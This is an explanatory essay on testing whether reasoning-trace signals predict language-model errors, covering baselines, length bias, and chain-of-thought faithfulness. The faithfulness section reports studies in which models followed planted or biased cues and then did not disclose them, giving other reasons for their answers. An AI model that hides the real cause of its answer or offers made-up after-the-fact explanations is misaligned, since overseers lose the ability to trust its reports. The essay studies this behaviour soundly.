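Comparing samples from the same question removes differences in difficulty, but a score can still depend on the answer. The most common answer to a question is more likely to be right than a rare one, so agreement among samples can also help separate right from wrong answers within a question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with the share of samples that gave the same answer, using questions where ten samples included both right and wrong answers. In two sets of about 1,000 such questions, the probe had within-question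 AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637, while agreement had 0.637 and 0.669. The probe was well above chance, but on this evidence it has no clear advantage over counting answers.

The best evidence for a signal that depends on neither difficulty nor the answer comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). It uses hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each response and excludes responses that state an answer in those tokens. On 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same question, the hidden states distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). Log-probabilities combined with features of the question identified the right response in only 52% of the pairs.

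The same study tested a classifier that uses only the words, a control that earlier probe studies lacked. Using TF-IDF on the same 48 tokens, it chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. The opening of a response can therefore contain some information about whether the response will succeed, but finding it didn't require hidden states. The result is based on 43 questions and an unusual type of model that passes its states through the same layers repeatedly, so it needs to be repeated with other questions and models.

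### A procedure for a fair test

None of these checks is enough alone, but together they make a workable test of a trajectory score:

1. Match the computing cost. Count every token that the trajectory method uses, including continuations, judgements and condensed traces, and let the answer-only baseline spend the same amount on extra samples. For resampling methods, also compare continuing a partial trace with starting again. Bulut found that a trace often seemed to reach a breakthrough only because the rest of the solution now fitted the token limit. Once fresh attempts got the same total number of tokens, only one of 178 combinations of problem and model still counted as a breakthrough, although 84 of the 178 counted as unsolved.

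2. Build the strongest answer-only baseline available. This will usually combine agreement, stated confidence and semantic entropy. Both methods should judge the same answer, as in the fixed-answer comparison for text embeddings.

3. Add length and difficulty to the baseline. Length can be the number of tokens or steps, or the current step number for a monitor that works during a run. Difficulty can come from the question's text, its topic, or how often other models solve it. Check the correctness labels for length bias as well. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that response length looked like a competitive measure of uncertainty when labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference answer. It ranked last when a language model judged correctness, which agreed better with human judgement.

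4. Compare several traces of the same question. This can't cover questions where every attempt was wrong, so also take the questions on which all the sampled answers agree, and check whether the score separates right from wrong there beyond what length and difficulty predict.

5. Remove the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then retrain the score and test it again. Damage the reasoning while keeping the answer, and check that the score gets worse.

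6. Keep whole questions out of training, including all their traces, and then whole benchmarks. Fix the weights and cut-offs before looking at the test results.

7. Report the gain over the full baseline with an interval. Fit one predictor on the baseline $B$ and another on the baseline with the trajectory score $T$, and calculate

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}(B+T)-\mathrm{AUROC}(B)$$

on the same held-out questions. To get the interval, resample the questions many times, keeping all the traces of a question together. Treating the traces as independent would make the interval too narrow. In the example with success rates of 90% and 30%, 1,000 traces from 100 questions estimate the model's accuracy only about as precisely as 230 traces from separate questions.

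Bulut ran a test of this kind on early signals, including token entropy and the geometry of hidden states over the first 512 tokens. Adding these signals to a baseline that used only the question and the model's identity raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to 0.167). The test set had only 17 problems, so the result is compatible with no gain or a large one.

Even a narrower interval can leave it unclear whether probes beat a simple rule. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), an average of five probes beat a rule based on length by 0.026, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.050. With a different weighting of the training examples, the gain was 0.017 and the interval included zero, running from −0.007 to 0.040. A tester who hadn't chosen the weighting in advance could have reported either result.

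## When the written reasoning does not show how the answer was reached

A score can pass all of these checks and still depend on text that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A model might settle on 18 immediately and write the working afterwards. If the working includes "wait, let me check that", the model may only be imitating careful solutions in its training data. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

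Two papers from 2023 gave early evidence that traces can be unfaithful, either because they leave out a cause of the answer or because they have no effect on it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts changed models' answers, but the traces never mentioned the bias. For example, if every worked example in a prompt has (A) as its answer, a model might choose (A) again and give some other reason. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers sometimes do not depend on their written reasoning.

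### Inserting a thought into the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote part of the models' reasoning traces themselves to test whether the models would follow them. They used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, for example Einstein in the list of scientists.

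The researchers began the model's reasoning with a first-person hint to leave that item out. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" hint gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Three open models answered each request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, giving 45,000 responses. After each of the 30,000 responses with a hint, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

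| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Admitted extreme hint | Admitted plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints clearly changed the answers, so the text in a trace can affect these models' answers. This is weaker evidence that ordinary reasoning affects them, because each hint is an instruction, and a model that follows instructions in its trace could still reach an answer before writing its usual reasoning.

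The models disclosed the extreme hints in 8% of cases on average and the plausible ones in 40%, so the paper's headline figure of over 90% non-disclosure applies only to the extreme hints. The rates for plausible hints may be too low, because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after every response with a hint, even when the response still listed the item. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of its responses to plausible hints. If none of those responses counted as a disclosure, the model disclosed the hint in about 63% of the cases where it left the item out. The same correction raises its rate for extreme hints only to about 7%.

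The experiment gives people who want to detect errors a reason to read the trace instead of asking the model to explain itself afterwards. The trace contained the real cause of the omission, which was often missing from the explanation.

### Swapping in a trace from another question

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, wanted to rule out the possibility that the words of a trace don't matter and the model only uses the extra tokens as time to compute the answer in its hidden states. They trained three small models on GSM8K and sorted 128 traces from each training run into ten groups by length. They then replaced each whole trace with five others from the same group, so that the model had about the same number of tokens to compute with, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell.

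Suppose a model gives the answer 18 a probability of 0.95 after its own trace and 0.03 after a trace about muffins. The drop is 0.92, the average for one training run of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One run of Gemma 3 1B had an average drop of only 0.05. The drops were statistically significant in every run, so the words in the trace affected the answers, though sometimes only slightly.

However, a trace about muffins contains the wrong numbers and probably ends with a different total. A model that copied the last total would show a large drop even if it used none of the earlier steps. The test also can't show whether a hesitation reflected real doubt. A better test of that would remove only the hesitations and see whether the answer distribution changed.

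Scores based on wording have another problem, which is the paper's main subject. Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer does not directly push the model to write its reasoning in normal language. After such training, a Llama model wrote "2 − 25 = 23" on the way to the right answer, 23. A reader checking the steps would mark this as an error, although the model had apparently subtracted 2 from 25 and written the numbers in the wrong order. Llama's and Gemma's traces were also harder for other models to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions, as tested by having those models guess the answers from partial traces. Qwen's traces showed almost no difference.

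### Why a prediction needs only a correlation

An unfaithful trace can still help to predict errors if it has some feature that is more common when the answer is wrong. It has to reflect the cause of an error only if it is used to explain that error.

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), tentative words such as "might" and "could" made up a larger share of the text in incorrect mathematical explanations than in correct ones. The paper suggests in one place that models use such words as filler when their reasoning is flawed, and in another that they hedge because they are less certain. The words would predict errors equally well under either interpretation, but they would be a faithful sign of doubt only under the second.

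Suppose a score checks only whether a response contains a hedge. If a share $a$ of wrong responses and a share $b$ of right ones contain a hedge, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

The score doesn't depend on why a model hedges, so it works if the model hedges more often in wrong responses than in right ones. It fails, with an AUROC of 0.5, for a model that hedges by habit in 90% of both right and wrong responses and for a fluent model that hedges in 2% of both.

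#### A trace that hedges by habit

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, show how a model can acquire such a habit. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of it trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. A judge model rated how decisive the wording of each step was, from 0 to 1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the trained model sounded more hesitant, with an average rating of 0.46 compared with 0.80 before the training. But its confidence based on token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79, as did a measure that combines token probabilities with hidden states.

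The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less clear. Decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but confidence based on token probabilities also fell, from 0.91 to 0.82.

If a model habitually adds the same amount of hedging to every trace, AUROC does not change, because the scores stay in the same order. But a cut-off chosen for one model may be useless for another. *SELFDOUBT* adapts to each model by building lists of hedging and checking words from that model's unlabelled traces. It also uses the ratio of hedging to checking, which stays the same if a habit raises both counts in proportion. For example, 12 hedges and 4 checks give a ratio of 3, as do 24 hedges and 8 checks. A habit that adds only hedges still changes the ratio.

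Individual hesitations may also have little to do with the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) divided traces at the point where the model had committed to an answer. In three models, words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after that point as before it. A count of these words over the whole trace therefore includes many from after the answer was settled. Althoubi found that such counts also depend on trace length.

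Gani and colleagues also tested whether decisive wording goes with stable reasoning. They sampled ten continuations from just before a step and measured the share that were consistent with the step the model had originally written. Across traces, this share correlated only weakly with decisiveness (0.10), so hesitant wording is a poor guide to whether the model would reason the same way again. The share correlated much more strongly with confidence based on token probabilities (0.63), but part of that correlation may arise because both measures are affected by word choice.

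#### A trace that is fluent and wrong

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured hedging in models' answers, not their traces. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.57, close to the 0.56 that the paper reports for a three-level scale. Hedging does correlate with error, but flagging only hedged answers would have missed about three quarters of the errors.

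Some of the questions didn't specify who or what they were about, so the models had to guess. Of the answers they attempted, 52% were wrong, but only 5.7% stated an assumption or noted the missing information.

Reasoning traces can also be worded just as decisively when most of the answers are wrong as when most are right. Gani and colleagues found that a distilled 8B DeepSeek-R1 model answered 76% of legal reasoning questions correctly but only 6% of the questions in HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. The wording of its traces was almost equally decisive on both sets, with average scores of 0.67 and 0.68.

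The reply about correlation therefore holds only for features that differ between right and wrong traces, and hedging often does not differ. A fluent trace may still contain a contradiction or an arithmetic slip, or differ from other traces for the same question. These signs can appear even when the model expresses no doubt, though self-consistent errors may show none of them.

### Reasoning before stating confidence

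A model can also use its trace to judge its own answer. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek-R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it gave its answer first and its confidence afterwards. When they forced it to write a long trace before answering, its stated confidence became a much better guide to correctness, even on simple factual questions that don't normally require reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six reasoning models on six datasets and likewise found that extended reasoning made stated confidence more accurate.

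This need not contradict the finding that reasoning training made models' wording less faithful. Gani and colleagues compared the wording of the steps with internal confidence, while the other two studies compared a model's stated confidence with whether its answer was right. A model can use "wait" out of habit and still give a sensible confidence at the end.

Podolak and Verma suggest that a long trace helps because it lets the model explore its possible answers, much as drawing several samples does. If a model works through a problem four times in one trace and gets 18 three times and 12 once, it could reasonably state a confidence of about 75% in 18.

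An earlier version of the paper's abstract also describes a test in which a second model read only the trace and reconstructed very similar confidences. This suggests that the information is in the written text, and that the first model needs no special access to its own internal state to produce its confidence. The published abstract no longer mentions the test, so the result is best treated as preliminary. The second model might also have judged from the trace how difficult the question was, without using the rejected alternatives. Giving it the same trace with those alternatives removed would help show whether it used them.

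These results partly support the claim about trajectories, since a long trace can reveal uncertainty that a single answer hides. But semantic entropy was reliable even in the setting where the model's stated confidence was not, so sampling several answers already revealed much of that uncertainty.

### When the raw trace is hidden

Many of these methods require the complete trace. Hao and colleagues tested only open models because the thinking text of closed models isn't public. An interface may return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. This can vary between models and change over time, so testers should check the provider's current documentation before choosing a method.

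A summary might keep the useful evidence, for example by noting that the model got totals of 18 and 12 before choosing 18. It might also mention only the calculation that led to 18. The methods differ in how much this matters:

| Method | Does it work with only a summary? |
|---|---|
| Agreement among answers, semantic entropy, stated confidence | Yes, because these need only the model's answers |
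| Comparison of an agent's actions | Yes, if the tester records the tool calls and their results |
| Trace length | Only if the interface reports the number of reasoning tokens |
| Text embeddings, or a second model as reader | Partly, but the score describes the summary and needs new testing |
| Counts of hedging words | Unreliable, because the summary may not keep the original wording |
| Resampling from inside the trace, or swapping traces | No, because both need the exact text and a way to continue from it |
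| Token probabilities and hidden states along the trace | No, because a summary contains neither |

Losing the reasoning may matter less for agents, since it added nothing to the actions and observations in the test by Gill and colleagues. For written answers, a tester can ask the model to show its working in the visible response. This gives the tester some text to analyse, but the model may write it after finishing its hidden reasoning, so it could easily be an explanation made up afterwards.

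A tester can use an open model to find out how much information a summary loses, by computing a score on the raw traces, having another model summarise them, and computing the score again on the summaries. If the score's AUROC within questions is nearly as high on the summaries, the score may also be worth trying on a closed model, though the provider's summaries could leave out different details.
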